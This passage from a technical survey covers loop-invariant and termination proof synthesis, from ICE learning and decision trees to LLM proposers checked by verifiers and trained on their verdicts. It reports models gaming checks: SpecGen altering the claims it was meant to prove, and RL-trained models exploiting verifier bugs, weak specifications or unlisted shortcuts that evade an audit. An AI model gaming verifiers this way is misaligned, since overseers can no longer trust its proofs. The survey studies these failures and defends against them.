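Feldman, Immerman and colleagues (2019) studied invariants directly in *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference*. Their programs have n true-or-false variables, and the number of clauses in the invariant must be at most polynomial in n. The algorithm cannot read the program. It can only choose two conditions, α and β, and ask whether every step from a state satisfying α leads to a state satisfying β.

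They prove that some programs require exponentially many such queries, even if the algorithm has unlimited computing power, because the queries provide too little information. So no method of choosing queries can always halve the number of possible invariants with each query, the way a good question halves the possible answers in a game of twenty questions.

Their other main result compares ICE learning with IC3, also known as PDR, a leading algorithm for verifying hardware. Each ICE query checks whether a complete candidate is inductive, so α and β are always the same, whereas IC3 can check one piece of the invariant at a time. Feldman and colleagues constructed a class of programs for which a simplified version of IC3 needs polynomially many queries, while every algorithm limited to ICE queries needs exponentially many.

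One program in this class stores an n-bit number that starts at zero, and each pass of the loop adds an even number. The claim is that the bits are never all 1, which holds because the number stays even and so its lowest bit is always 0. To make the problem harder, the program can store the bits in any of n rotated orders, and a set of flags records which one. The invariant has one clause for each order, of the form "if this flag is set, this bit is 0".

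A method that excludes one bad state at a time would have to exclude every odd number in every order. The simplified IC3 starts from one bad state, described by the values of all its variables, and tries to drop these values one by one. It drops a value whenever no state reachable in at most one step fits the shorter description. Only "this flag is set and this bit is 1" remains, and excluding that removes half of all the states for that order at once. Finding the whole invariant takes about n² queries for an n-bit number, or roughly 4,000 for 64 bits.

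These worst-case results allow the checker to return the least helpful counterexamples, so they do not mean that IC3 is always faster than ICE learning. They also do not apply to a proposer that reads the source code, as a language model does. But reading the code does not make the general problem easy. Feldman and colleagues show that deciding whether a short invariant exists is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, which probably makes it harder than any problem in NP. Completing a program sketch is in the same class, and both problems involve deciding whether there is an object that works in all cases.

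Restricting the candidates can make the problem much easier. If the invariant can be built by joining conditions from a given pool with "and", the Houdini algorithm finds it in a polynomial number of solver calls.

### Learners before language models

Because the proposer and checker are separate, researchers could borrow methods from machine learning. An invariant divides states into those inside and outside it, so finding one resembles training a classifier. But ordinary classifiers tolerate a few errors and cannot learn from implications.

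In *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, Garg, Neider and colleagues adapted the decision tree, a standard classifier. Each branching point in the tree tests a condition such as x − y ≤ 4, and each leaf is labeled "inside" or "outside". A tree therefore represents a formula built with "and" and "or". The usual algorithm builds the tree from the top down, choosing at each point the condition that best separates positive from negative examples. It is fast because it never revisits a choice.

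Their system, ICE-DT, leaves the states in an implication unlabelled until they reach a leaf. Suppose it has the three counterexamples from the run above, and its first question is "is y ≤ 0?". The states (0, 0) and (0, −4) go to the "yes" side. Since (0, 0) is negative and (0, −4) has no label, the algorithm makes this leaf "outside", which excludes (0, −4). Because of the implication, (−3, 1) must then be excluded too. On the "no" side, the algorithm has to separate (−3, 1) from the positive example (0, 100), perhaps with the question "is x ≤ −3?". The resulting guess, "y > 0 and x > −3", is consistent with all three counterexamples but is not yet an invariant.

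Garg and colleagues found that ignoring implications when choosing questions made the trees about 20% larger and, on some simple programs, kept the guess-and-check loop from converging. One version of ICE-DT penalises questions that separate the two ends of an implication, because successful invariants usually put both ends on the same side. Garg and colleagues also turned off pruning, a standard step that simplifies a tree at the cost of a few errors.

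ICE-DT found invariants for all of the more than 50 test programs within the 60-second limit for each. The earlier solver-based ICE learner ran out of time on five of them. It took 244 seconds in total on the programs it solved, and the faster version of ICE-DT took 49 seconds on the same programs. The checker in these experiments looked first for counterexamples with small numbers, because loop invariants rarely involve large ones.

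Decision trees learn only from states. Code2Inv, a later system tested on 133 programs, uses a neural network that also takes the program itself as input. The network builds an invariant piece by piece and is trained by *reinforcement learning*, which means it receives a score for each attempt instead of a correct answer to copy. Very few early attempts pass every check, so a score based only on complete success would teach the network almost nothing. Counterexamples allow partial credit, because a guess that handles most of them correctly can score higher than one that handles few.

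CLN2INV instead makes logical conditions suitable for neural-network training, which works by making small adjustments that improve a score. A condition such as x ≥ c is either true or false, so a small change in c usually doesn't affect its truth at the states recorded from real runs, which gives no indication of whether to raise or lower c. CLN2INV replaces the condition with a smooth function that is close to 1 where the condition is clearly true and close to 0 where it is clearly false. It also replaces "and" with a smooth operation, such as multiplying the two values, so that 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Training can then adjust the coefficients gradually to fit the recorded states.

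The training result has to be converted back into an exact formula before the checker can test it. For the running program, training might produce something close to 4.98x + 3.01y = 299.7, which is not an invariant, but rounding the numbers gives the invariant 5x + 3y = 300. Rounding can also give a wrong formula, which the checker will reject.

*LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a language model with ICE learning. In the paper's comparison on 367 programs with linear arithmetic, the system solved 349, at least 86 more than ICE-DT, Code2Inv or CLN2INV. It still uses ICE-DT when the language model fails.

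## Language models that propose loop invariants

A general-purpose language model can propose an invariant without any special training. Given the program and the claim in a prompt, it writes a condition for the head of the loop, usually in C or SMT-LIB. The rate at which these conditions pass all three checks varies widely. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025), models given a series of guiding instructions succeeded at most 49% of the time. When Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3.2 for complete invariants, it solved 195 of their 367 programs with linear arithmetic. Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Loop Invariant Generation* that OpenAI's o1 solved all 133 programs of the Code2Inv benchmark with its first proposals.

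A wrong answer often contains most of a right one. The systems in this section differ mainly in how they use such near misses.

### From likely invariants to checked ones

The early paper *Can Large Language Models Reason about Program Invariants?* (Pei, Bieber and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's answers with the output of Daikon instead of testing them against a proof. Daikon runs a program on test inputs and reports conditions that were true in every run, so these conditions are only likely invariants. In the running program, y starts at 100 and each pass through the loop subtracts 5 from it. Suppose y instead starts at a number the user types in, and no test uses a number above 100. Then y ≤ 100 is true in every test, and a model that agreed perfectly with Daikon would propose it too, even though a larger input makes it false.

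In the same year, Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models*, sent the model's candidates to a program verifier, such as Frama-C for C programs, which rejects wrong ones. Their system, Loopy, needs the model only to supply the ingredients of an invariant. It filters them with Houdini, which reduces a pool of conditions to those that pass together. Suppose the model answers twice about the running program:

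- x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0
- x ≤ 60, and either x > 0 or y > 0

Neither answer is inductive, because a pass through the loop can make y ≥ 0 or x ≤ 60 false. Houdini deletes these two conditions, and the remaining two, one from each answer, together prove x > y. If the surviving conditions are too weak, Loopy prompts the model to repair them.

LEMUR, which Wu, Barrett and Narodytska also presented in 2023, treats each condition the model proposes as a possible step in a proof. If a verifier can prove the claim by assuming the condition, the condition becomes the next goal, and the model may propose further conditions to help prove it. If LEMUR cannot prove a condition, it can drop it and try another. It also puts counterexamples into the next prompt.

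LaM4Inv (2024) filters candidate invariants with bounded model checking, which examines program runs for a limited number of loop iterations. According to *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025), the language model generates candidates, the bounded check removes incorrect conditions, and the system reassembles the rest into a new invariant. Bounded checking alone would be unsound, but it is safe as a filter because an SMT solver checks the reassembled invariant.

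The bounded check also removes fewer candidates than Houdini does. For example, no bounded check can remove y ≥ 0 from the running example's candidates, because it is true in every run. But keeping y ≥ 0 can make the reassembled invariant fail the preservation check.

### Asking for pieces of an invariant

Clause2Inv, which Cao, Wu and colleagues published in 2025, prompts the model only for *atomic conditions*, which contain no "and" or "or", such as x ≥ 0. A search program then joins them into candidate invariants. For example, given x ≥ 0, y > 0 and x > y, it can construct "x ≥ 0, and either y > 0 or x > y", which proves the claim about the running example program. Houdini could not construct this invariant because it joins conditions only with "and".

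Clause2Inv's next prompt depends on which check failed, according to *BALI* (Wang, Wang and Cheng, 2026). If the entry check failed, Clause2Inv prompts the model for conditions that fit the starting state better. If the preservation check failed, it stores the counterexample and shows it to the model. If the exit check failed, it prompts the model for stronger conditions.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. Ten atomic conditions give 45 pairs joined by "or". With the original ten, that makes 55 conditions, and there are 2^55 subsets of these to join with "and".

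LimICE, a system by Fan and colleagues, builds an invariant from a sequence of *lemmas* instead of searching for the whole invariant at once. Each lemma must be true on entry to the loop, and each pass must preserve it, given the lemmas already in the sequence. In the running example, x ≥ 0 can be the first lemma because it is inductive by itself. The condition "x > 0 or y > 0" is inductive only with the help of x ≥ 0, so it can be the second lemma. Together they prove the claim, and LimICE can find them in separate, much smaller searches.

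LimICE first collects conditions from the program text: the assumptions about the input, the claim, and the branch tests and their negations. It then asks the model for atomic conditions and searches for lemmas that are either a clause of at most two conditions joined by "or" or several such clauses joined by "and". If the model only repeats conditions it has already supplied, LimICE lists the lemmas found so far in a second prompt and asks the model why they do not prove the claim. It includes the model's answer in a request for the missing conditions. If the search still finds no lemma, LimICE passes the remaining counterexamples to ICE-DT, the decision-tree learner.

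To test the search separately from the model, Fan and colleagues recorded ten rounds of atomic conditions from DeepSeek V3.2 and gave the same conditions to LimICE's search and to Clause2Inv's. Averaged over five such recordings, LimICE's search solved 309 of the 367 linear problems and Clause2Inv's solved 298. On 50 nonlinear problems, whose invariants may contain products of variables, the scores were 46 and 36.

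The lemma sequence and the fallback matter more when the model is weak. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, LimICE solved 326 linear problems, of which ICE-DT finished 39. With the same model, Clause2Inv solved 258 and LaM4Inv solved 221. ICE-DT could not help with the nonlinear problems because its trees test only linear conditions, and the number of these that LimICE solved fell from 47 to 32.

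### Keeping the correct part of a wrong answer

VerIbmc, the system in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, calls a language model only after cheaper methods fail. It first runs the C verifier ESBMC on the unchanged program. If ESBMC cannot decide the claim, VerIbmc lists every simple comparison between two variables, or between a variable and a constant from the program, and keeps those that ESBMC proves inductive. Only if these are not enough does it ask the model for an invariant. One of the test programs shows what happens next:

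```
x = 1; y = any integer
while x <= 10:
    y = 10 - x
    x = x + 1
```

The claim is that y < 10 when the loop ends. Listing comparisons yields x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0, neither of which constrains y. The model may then propose "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". This proposal fails at entry because y can start at any value. VerIbmc splits it at the "and" and checks each part. It discards y = 0 but keeps "x = 1 or x + y = 11", which is true at the start because x is 1, and after every pass because the new values of x and y add up to 11. The loop ends with x at least 11, so y is at most 0, which proves the claim.

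VerIbmc tests each part separately, so it can reject a part that is inductive only together with another. For example, it would reject "x > 0 or y > 0" for the running program, although LimICE could use it as a second lemma.

The next prompt lists which parts ESBMC has proved, refuted or left undecided, but leaves out the counterexamples. Adding them did not improve the results and often made them worse, especially with small models, perhaps because models miss relevant details in longer prompts. Most of the problems that VerIbmc solved with a model's help needed little feedback, with 65% taking a single round and 85% at most five.

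VerIbmc solved 437 of 499 benchmark problems with at least one combination of model and settings, but 189 of these did not need a language model. ESBMC alone decided 114, the list of simple comparisons was enough for another 75, and the remaining 248 needed a model.

An earlier system from 2024 also paired language models with ESBMC. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the verifier's development, explains that this pairing suits k-induction because k-induction can fail to prove a true claim as stated, and valid invariants from the model give it extra assumptions. Invalid invariants go back to the model for refinement.

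### Finding the faulty step in the model's reasoning

A counterexample shows that a guess is wrong but not which mistake led to it. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, built a system called LORIS that looks for the mistake. Their main example is this loop, where m is a positive integer:

```
a = 0; j = 1
while j <= m:
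    either a = a + 1 or a = a - 1
    j = j + 1
```

The claim is that a ends between −m and m. GPT-4o proposed three conditions:

- −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1
- j ≥ 1
- m > 0

All three conditions are true on entry, and each pass preserves them, but together they fail the exit check. When the loop ends, the false guard implies only that j > m. The state m = 1, j = 10, a = 9 satisfies all three conditions and ends the loop, but a is greater than m.

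When Li and colleagues told the model only that its conditions were correct but insufficient, it replaced the first one with the claim itself, −m ≤ a ≤ m. That condition is not inductive because a pass that starts with a = m can raise a to m + 1.

LORIS instead prompts the model for a step-by-step proof of the obligation that failed. In this case, the proof went from "j > m" straight to "j = m + 1". A separate language model session translates each step into a logical implication, and an SMT solver checks each implication. The solver refutes "if j > m, then j = m + 1", because j could be larger than m + 1. LORIS then identifies the faulty step in the next prompt and states that its premise does not imply its conclusion.

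The model responded by adding the missing upper bound, j ≤ m + 1. The bound holds on entry, and each pass preserves it because a pass starts only if j ≤ m and raises j by one. When the loop ends, j > m, so j must equal m + 1. The first condition then becomes −m ≤ a ≤ m, which is the claim.

The translation into logic is unreliable. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 correct. One common error was translating the assignment "x = x + 1" as an equation, which no number satisfies. A bad translation can make the model search for a mistake it didn't make, but Frama-C still checks the final invariant.

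The method also works less well when each step is sensible but the overall approach is wrong. In one unsolved program, a branch that replaces y with −y can never execute because its entry conditions contradict each other. The model treated y as possibly negative and kept revising its conditions for that case. In another, the invariant needed two cases depending on a flag, but the model kept weakening or deleting the invariant.

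Li and colleagues also combined LORIS with LaM4Inv's bounded filter, which collects correct conditions from several answers. With GPT-4.1, the share of successful runs rose only from 93.1% to 93.6%. With the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, the combination used about a quarter fewer tokens.

### Several phases, arrays and pointers

Most of these benchmarks consist of short programs with one loop and a few integers. One way to make such a program harder is to make the loop behave differently in different phases. In an example from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, x and y start at 0 and x rises by one on each pass, while the change in y depends on x. The claim is that y = 0 if the loop stops at x = 10,000. The invariant needs a separate formula for each phase:

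| Phase | Change in y per pass | First guess | Final formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 4000 | +1 | y = x | y = x, and x ≥ 0 |
| 4000 ≤ x < 5000 | +4 | y = 4x − 16,000 | y = 4x − 12,000 |
| 5000 ≤ x < 6000 | −4 | y = 25,000 − 3x | y = 28,000 − 4x |
| x ≥ 6000 | −1 | y = −x | y = 10,000 − x |

The model found all the phase boundaries at once but got the arithmetic wrong in three of the four phases. Generating a new invariant after each failure could lose the parts that were already right.

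Wang and colleagues' system, CLOVER, extracts the branches from the program and prompts the model about each one separately. It gets several candidates per branch, joins one candidate from each branch with "or", and sends the result to an SMT solver. In the example, the solver returned the counterexample x = 5000, y = 4000. This state belongs to the third phase, so CLOVER requested a new formula for that phase only.

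When preservation fails, the states before and after the pass may belong to different branches, and either branch's formula could need repair. To decide which, CLOVER asks the language model whether the program can reach the state before the pass. A wrong answer can waste the remaining time.

CLOVER solved 35 of 54 multiphase programs. The other systems based on language models solved between 18 and 29, although all of them used the same model, GPT-5.1. LORIS solved the fewest, 18. Its feedback can correct an error within a formula but does not prompt the model to divide the formula into cases. ImplCheck, a tool for multiphase loops that uses no language model, solved 22.

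Many of the programs that CLOVER could not solve compute remainders, for example to return a counter to 0 after 999. The loop then alternates between phases instead of moving through them in order, so an invariant may have to relate variables across whole cycles.

Programs with arrays need invariants that cover any number of entries. If a loop sets the entries of an array to 0 one by one, for example, the natural invariant is "every entry before position i is 0". King, Koutavas and Kovács (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning*, tested a system called NeuroInv on 150 Java programs, of which at least 63 use arrays and 21 have several loops in a row. NeuroInv works backwards from the claim at the end of the program. For each stretch of code without a loop, the model calculates the *weakest precondition*, the most general condition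 that guarantees the desired result afterwards. The preceding loop has to establish this condition, and the invariant of that loop then becomes the goal for the code before it.

In NeuroInv, the language model checks its own invariants for preservation and exit, and revises any that fail. These checks only improve the guess. The final verdict comes from the verifier OpenJML, whose counterexamples guide further repairs. NeuroInv had a success rate of 99.5%.

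King and colleagues also ran SpecGen, an earlier system that writes whole specifications for Java programs. It changed the given assumptions or the claim to be proved in about 68% of the programs. They counted these cases as failures because proving an altered claim does not prove the original.

VerIbmc's benchmark includes 154 programs from SV-COMP, the yearly competition for software verifiers. This set contains pointers and nested loops, and it was not limited to programs that a simple front end can read. With its best model, VerIbmc solved 85 of the 154 programs (55%), compared with 95% of the Code2Inv programs. CPAchecker, a verifier without machine learning, solved 76. The SV-COMP set still leaves out much of what real software contains, such as concurrency and data structures that grow in memory.

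### Reported results

The table lists each system's main result. The LEMUR figure comes from Bharti and colleagues, and the LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv figures come from Li and colleagues.

| System | What the model writes | Final check | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEMUR | whole conditions | C verifiers, such as ESBMC | 107 of 133 |
| LaM4Inv | whole invariants | SMT solver | 309 of 316 |
| Clause2Inv | atomic conditions | SMT solver | 312 of 316 |
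| LimICE | atomic conditions | SMT solver | 349 of 367 linear, 47 of 50 nonlinear |
| VerIbmc | whole invariants | ESBMC | 431 of 499 |
| LORIS | whole invariants and proofs | Frama-C | 445 of 460, plus 45 of 50 nonlinear |
| NeuroInv | invariants and preconditions | OpenJML | 99.5% of 150 |
| CLOVER | one formula per branch | SMT solver | 35 of 54 multiphase, 355 of 366 others |

These counts can't be used to rank the systems, because they depend on the scoring method, the benchmark and the model. LORIS's count includes every program solved in at least one of five runs with GPT-4.1. VerIbmc's count is from the best of three runs, and 14 of its successes are valid only if integers are unbounded. Fan and colleagues ran Clause2Inv with DeepSeek V3.2 on their larger and partly harder benchmark, where it solved 311 of 367 problems.

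### Do stronger models make repair unnecessary?

Bharti and colleagues' system prompts a language model for an invariant, checks it with the solver z3, and returns a counterexample or syntax error to the model if the check fails. OpenAI's o1 solved all 133 programs at the first attempt. The smaller o1-mini solved 128 at the first attempt and the other five at the second. LEMUR with GPT-4 had needed an average of 4.7 proposals per program and left 26 programs unsolved.

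VerIbmc's results show the same pattern. Its list of simple comparisons and its splitting of wrong answers together raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 307 to 342. The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS found the simple conditions without help, and its score rose only from 428 to 431, with two of the three runs of the full system solving exactly 428.

The Code2Inv programs are a weak test of this question, though. ICE-DT, which uses no language model, solved 128 of the 133 programs in Fan and colleagues' slightly revised version. The programs have been public since 2018, so a model's training data may include them, or even their invariants.

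On broader benchmarks, LimICE solved 349 linear problems with DeepSeek V3.2, while the model solved 195 when asked for complete invariants. Most of the gain came from asking for atomic conditions and searching for lemmas, which raised the total to 322 before Fan and colleagues added the conditions from the program text, the second prompt and ICE-DT.

LORIS shows a similar pattern with OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. For 324 of the 460 programs, the model's first answer was correct in at least one of five runs. LORIS solved another 111 only after feedback. With o4-mini, 66% of successful runs needed feedback, compared with 41% for GPT-4.1, which is not a specialised reasoning model. When o4-mini needed feedback, it took only 1.19 rounds on average.

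Some of LORIS's gain may come from asking again, since feedback also gives the model more attempts at a program. Wang and colleagues tested targeted repair more directly by changing CLOVER so that, after a failed check, GPT-5.1 saw the counterexample and rewrote the whole invariant instead of one branch's formula. CLOVER then solved 27 multiphase programs, down from 35, partly because the model introduced errors into formulas that had been correct. Targeted repair therefore still helped GPT-5.1 on these harder loops.

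## Training and ranking proposers with the verifier's verdicts

The systems described so far use each verdict only for the problem at hand. But every check also produces a labelled example, made up of a program, a candidate invariant and the verifier's verdict. Researchers have used such examples to train models that rank candidates before the verifier checks them, and to train proposers to write better candidates.

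### Sorting candidates before checking them

Chakraborty, Lahiri and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking LLM-Generated Loop Invariants for Program Verification*, found that GPT-3.5 produced about 190 candidates, on average, before one passed verification. They built a ranker, iRank, to place good candidates earlier in the list.

iRank starts from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text so that similar texts get similar lists. A small neural network transforms the embeddings of the problem and of each candidate. Training adjusts this network until accepted invariants end up close to their problem and refuted ones far from it. For a new problem, iRank sorts the candidates by closeness, and the solver z3 checks them in that order.

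Chakraborty and colleagues split 541 problems into five groups, trained a separate ranker for each, and tested every ranker on problems it had not seen. The rankers put the correct invariant at a median position of 4 among GPT-3.5's candidates, compared with 31 in random order, and at 2 among GPT-4's, compared with 5. Random order is the fair baseline because sampling stopped at the first correct invariant, which therefore came last in the model's own order. Ranking by the embeddings without training did no better than chance, so the improvement came from training on the verifier's verdicts.

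A ranker's mistakes only waste time, since z3 still checks whichever candidate the ranker puts first. Ranking helps most when checks are slow, or when a person has to deal with each failed proof. It saves little if generating candidates takes longer than checking them.

Another option is to check several candidates at once. When Wei and colleagues took the fastest of eight GPT-5.2 candidates, Quokka solved 25 problems that UAutomizer could not solve within a minute, up from 21 with a single candidate. Using more than eight did not help, because the parallel queries competed for memory and processors.

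### Training on a verifier's own invariants

When UAutomizer proves a claim, it also outputs the invariants it used, which seem to be ready-made correct answers to train on. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o write new C programs modelled on SV-COMP examples that were not in their test set, then ran UAutomizer on the new programs. After discarding programs that did not compile or whose claims were false, they had 3,589 programs with invariants.

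They used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. On 866 test problems, the fine-tuned model wrote 431 correct invariants, up only slightly from 419. With its help, Quokka solved seven problems that UAutomizer could not solve within a minute, up from five. It still solved none that UAutomizer could not solve within 500 seconds. GPT-5.2, with no special training, wrote 710 correct invariants.

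Pinto and colleagues blame the training data. UAutomizer's invariants are correct, but they often reflect how the verifier searched more than how the program works, and some run to thousands of characters. Pinto and colleagues list four requirements for an invariant worth training on:

- it is neither "true" nor "false";
- the verifier can prove that it holds at every arrival at the loop head;
- with its help, the verifier proves the claim, and does so faster than without it;
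- it is short.

The WONDA pipeline begins with a mechanical clean-up that removes always-true conditions, such as n ≤ n, and unnecessary brackets and type conversions. Removing a type conversion can change an invariant's meaning if a number overflows, so WONDA relies on a later check by the verifier.

Next, a language model, Kimi K2 Thinking, writes four simpler versions of each invariant longer than 20 characters. It might turn a list of cases such as "i = 1 or i = 2 or i = 3" into a range, or replace many cases with one equation. The new version may be weaker than the old one, stronger or different in some other way, provided that UAutomizer can prove the new invariant and can use it to prove the claim. About 55% of the 11,980 rewrites passed both checks.

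WONDA turned 4,000 raw invariants into 7,284 training examples. Only 2,768 of these made verification faster, so most of the training set fails the third requirement. Pinto and colleagues kept the slower ones because those invariants still prove their claims.

### What cleaner data achieved

The main test used 123 loops from 72 C programs on which UAutomizer alone needs more than 15 seconds. Each model proposed one invariant per loop, and Pinto and colleagues repeated the experiment three times. They ran Quokka's two queries and the original problem in parallel, with a limit of 600 seconds, and counted whichever route finished first. UAutomizer alone averaged 193 seconds. The times below include the wait for the model's answer, and arrows separate the values before and after fine-tuning.

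| Model | Invariants proved correct | Loops verified faster | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.5% → 27.9% | 12.2% → 14.1% | 183.0 → 174.1 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8% → 44.4% | 11.1% → 24.7% | 185.7 → 165.7 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8% → 42.8% | 10.8% → 21.7% | 181.7 → 166.7 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.3% → 43.4% | 13.6% → 18.4% | 183.6 → 162.9 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% → 45.5% | 5.4% → 18.4% | 186.4 → 169.2 s |
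| Mistral-7B | 18.4% → 31.4% | 7.3% → 16.0% | 186.9 → 169.4 s |
| GPT-OSS-120B, not fine-tuned | 58.0% | 27.4% | 167.6 s |
| GPT-5.2, not fine-tuned | 72.4% | 37.1% | 163.4 s |

The fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 matched GPT-5.2 on average time, although GPT-5.2 wrote far more correct invariants and sped up twice as many loops. This is partly because waiting for GPT-5.2's answers added about 8 seconds to its average. A few very slow loops also dominate the average. UAutomizer ran out of time on 20 of the 123 loops, and quickly solving one more of those lowers the average by almost 5 seconds. The fine-tuned model solved four, four and two of them in its three runs, and GPT-5.2 solved three, two and three. The tie is therefore evidence that a small model can save as much time as a large one on this set, but not that it is as good at finding invariants.

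Pinto and colleagues also trained models on the raw invariants and on the cleaned-up ones without rewriting. Training on raw data sometimes made a model worse. On 239 easier loops, Qwen3-4B's share of correct invariants fell from 42% to 27% after training on raw data, but rose to 51% with the full pipeline. Llama-3.1-8B improved with raw data, but less than with rewritten data. The rewritten set is also nearly twice as large as the raw one, which may explain some of its advantage.

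### Learning from failed attempts

WONDA trains its model only on finished invariants. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, also train theirs to repair broken ones. They work with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and make small changes to correct invariants, such as deleting a condition or tightening a bound. Each altered invariant that the verifier rejects becomes a training example, in which the input is the program, the broken invariant and the error message, and the desired answer is the original invariant.

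The certificate "x ≥ 0, and either y > 0 or x > y" for the running program would yield one such example. With x ≥ 0 deleted, a pass through the loop can make the remaining condition false, and the model has to learn to restore x ≥ 0.

King and Koutavas used 1,600 verified programs to make about 18,000 repair examples and 3,000 examples in which they deleted an invariant. They then removed every loop invariant from 472 other Dafny programs and asked two small models to supply them. The share of programs verified rose from 8.1% to 50.8% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 9.3% to 53.6% for Qwen3.5-4B, with one attempt per method.

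Most of this gain came from the 3,000 deletion examples, which alone brought Gemma to 44.3%. Adding the examples of repairing broken invariants, under the same training settings, raised this to 48.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference was significant when the model had five attempts and was shown the verifier's errors (50.4% against 45.6%), but the larger dataset also meant about seven times as many training steps. The extra attempts added at most 3.1 percentage points to any fine-tuned model's score, perhaps because each training example covers a single repair rather than several in a row.

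Di, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, used the verifier Verus to filter training data on a much larger scale. They had models write Rust programs with specifications and proofs, and kept the 6.9 million that Verus accepted. When a model fixed a rejected proof, they also kept the failed version with its correction. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on this data proved 49% of tasks drawn from real systems, at 2% of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which proved 54%. Loop invariants appear in fewer than 10% of those tasks, so the result is more about proof annotations in general than about invariants.

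### Reinforcement learning with a live verifier

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply reinforcement learning, the method behind Code2Inv, to language models. They base the score on a verifier's detailed error report. In one task, *annotation repair*, the model gets a correct program and its specification, but no loop invariants or other hints for the verifier. It has up to 20 turns to edit its annotations, run the verifier and submit.

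The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so it needs some of them to score higher than others. Like Code2Inv, the system therefore gives partial credit. Before the model starts, Ma and colleagues count the proof obligations in each category c, such as invariants or final claims. If N_c is this count and e_c is the number of failures the verifier reports, the score for the category is

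r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c.

The *obligation ratio* Ω is the weighted average of these scores. In annotation repair, invariants have weight 1, final claims ½, and other categories ¼. A complete and honest proof earns a bonus of 2.

Some of the obligations are *hidden probes*, which come from a reference proof that the model never sees. The verifier tests whether the model's own annotations imply each condition in that proof. Suppose the reference proof for the running program uses the two invariants x ≥ 0 and "y > 0 or x > y", and the only other obligation is the claim x > y. Four candidates would then score as follows:

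| Candidate | Probes proved | Claim proved | Ω | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0 of 2 | no | 0 | 0 |
| x ≥ 0 | 1 of 2 | no | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 5x + 3y = 300 | 1 of 2 | yes | ⅔ | 2⅔ |
| both reference invariants | 2 of 2 | yes | 1 | 3 |

The condition "true" scores zero because it doesn't help prove any of the fixed obligations. If the model's own invariants counted as obligations, it could gain points by writing many trivial ones. The equation misses one probe, x = −30, y = 150, which satisfies it, but with the bonus it still scores far higher than any incomplete proof. The model can therefore get a high score with a certificate that differs from the reference.

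Ma and colleagues also keep the specification fixed. An automatic audit compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for commands that make the verifier assume something without proof. A submission that verifies only because it changed the specification scores below a partial proof of the original specification. A submission that contains an unproved assumption scores lower than submitting nothing.

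On DafnyBench, a collection of verified Dafny programs, training raised the share of held-out annotation-repair problems that the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 solved from 67.4% to 76.7%. Smaller models also improved, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 26.6% to 51.6%. The largest gain, from 3.1% to 68.8%, was on SWE-Proof, whose problems represent changes to real Python projects. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Ma and colleagues report the saved version of each model that did best on the held-out problems.

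Partial credit made little difference to annotation repair on DafnyBench, where a model trained with a pass-or-fail reward reached 75.2%. Partial credit mattered much more when the model also had to write the program. Fine-tuning on the reference proofs lowered the score to 60.9%, although King and Koutavas found gains with much weaker models. Ma and colleagues suggest that a model does not learn from finished proofs what to try after a failure. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 95.4% of the same problems without this training.

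### Why training raises the stakes for soundness

An untrained proposer will exploit a flaw in the checker only occasionally, by accident. Training can turn the accident into a habit.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem it cannot solve, and one happens to trigger a bug that makes the verifier accept it. With a pass-or-fail reward, that attempt scores 1 and the other seven score 0. The training method measures how many standard deviations each score is from the group's average, and the false success is about 2.6 above it. Training then makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, and does so more strongly when fewer attempts in the group succeed.

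Supervised fine-tuning carries a milder form of this risk. If the verifier wrongly accepts an invariant, the invariant enters the training set as a correct answer, and the model may learn to write others like it. But fine-tuning does not keep testing the verifier for more such errors.

This can happen even when the verifier has no bug. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes models that learned to exploit weak specifications while the verifier judged every formal claim correctly. Models can therefore learn to exploit flaws anywhere in the trusted base, including the specification and the program that generates the obligations.

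Ma and colleagues' audit protects the specification more reliably than the proof. It only has to compare the submission with a known original to check the specification, but it catches unproved assumptions using a list of forbidden commands, which has to be complete for each language. In the runs with their largest model, audit failures fell almost to zero on DafnyBench. This shows that the model stopped using the listed shortcuts, but the audit cannot detect any that are missing from the list.

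## Ranking functions for proving that loops terminate

Loop invariants prove only partial correctness, so termination needs a separate proof. Testing cannot show that a loop runs forever, because a run stopped after an hour might have ended a minute later. A ranking function reduces termination to a condition on each pass through the loop, so a single pass can refute a wrongly guessed ranking function. The cycle of guess and counterexample therefore works for termination too.

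### Three kinds of ranking function

*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines three common kinds of ranking function. In each definition, s is the state before a pass through the loop and s′ is the state after it, and the conditions must hold for every pass the program can make.

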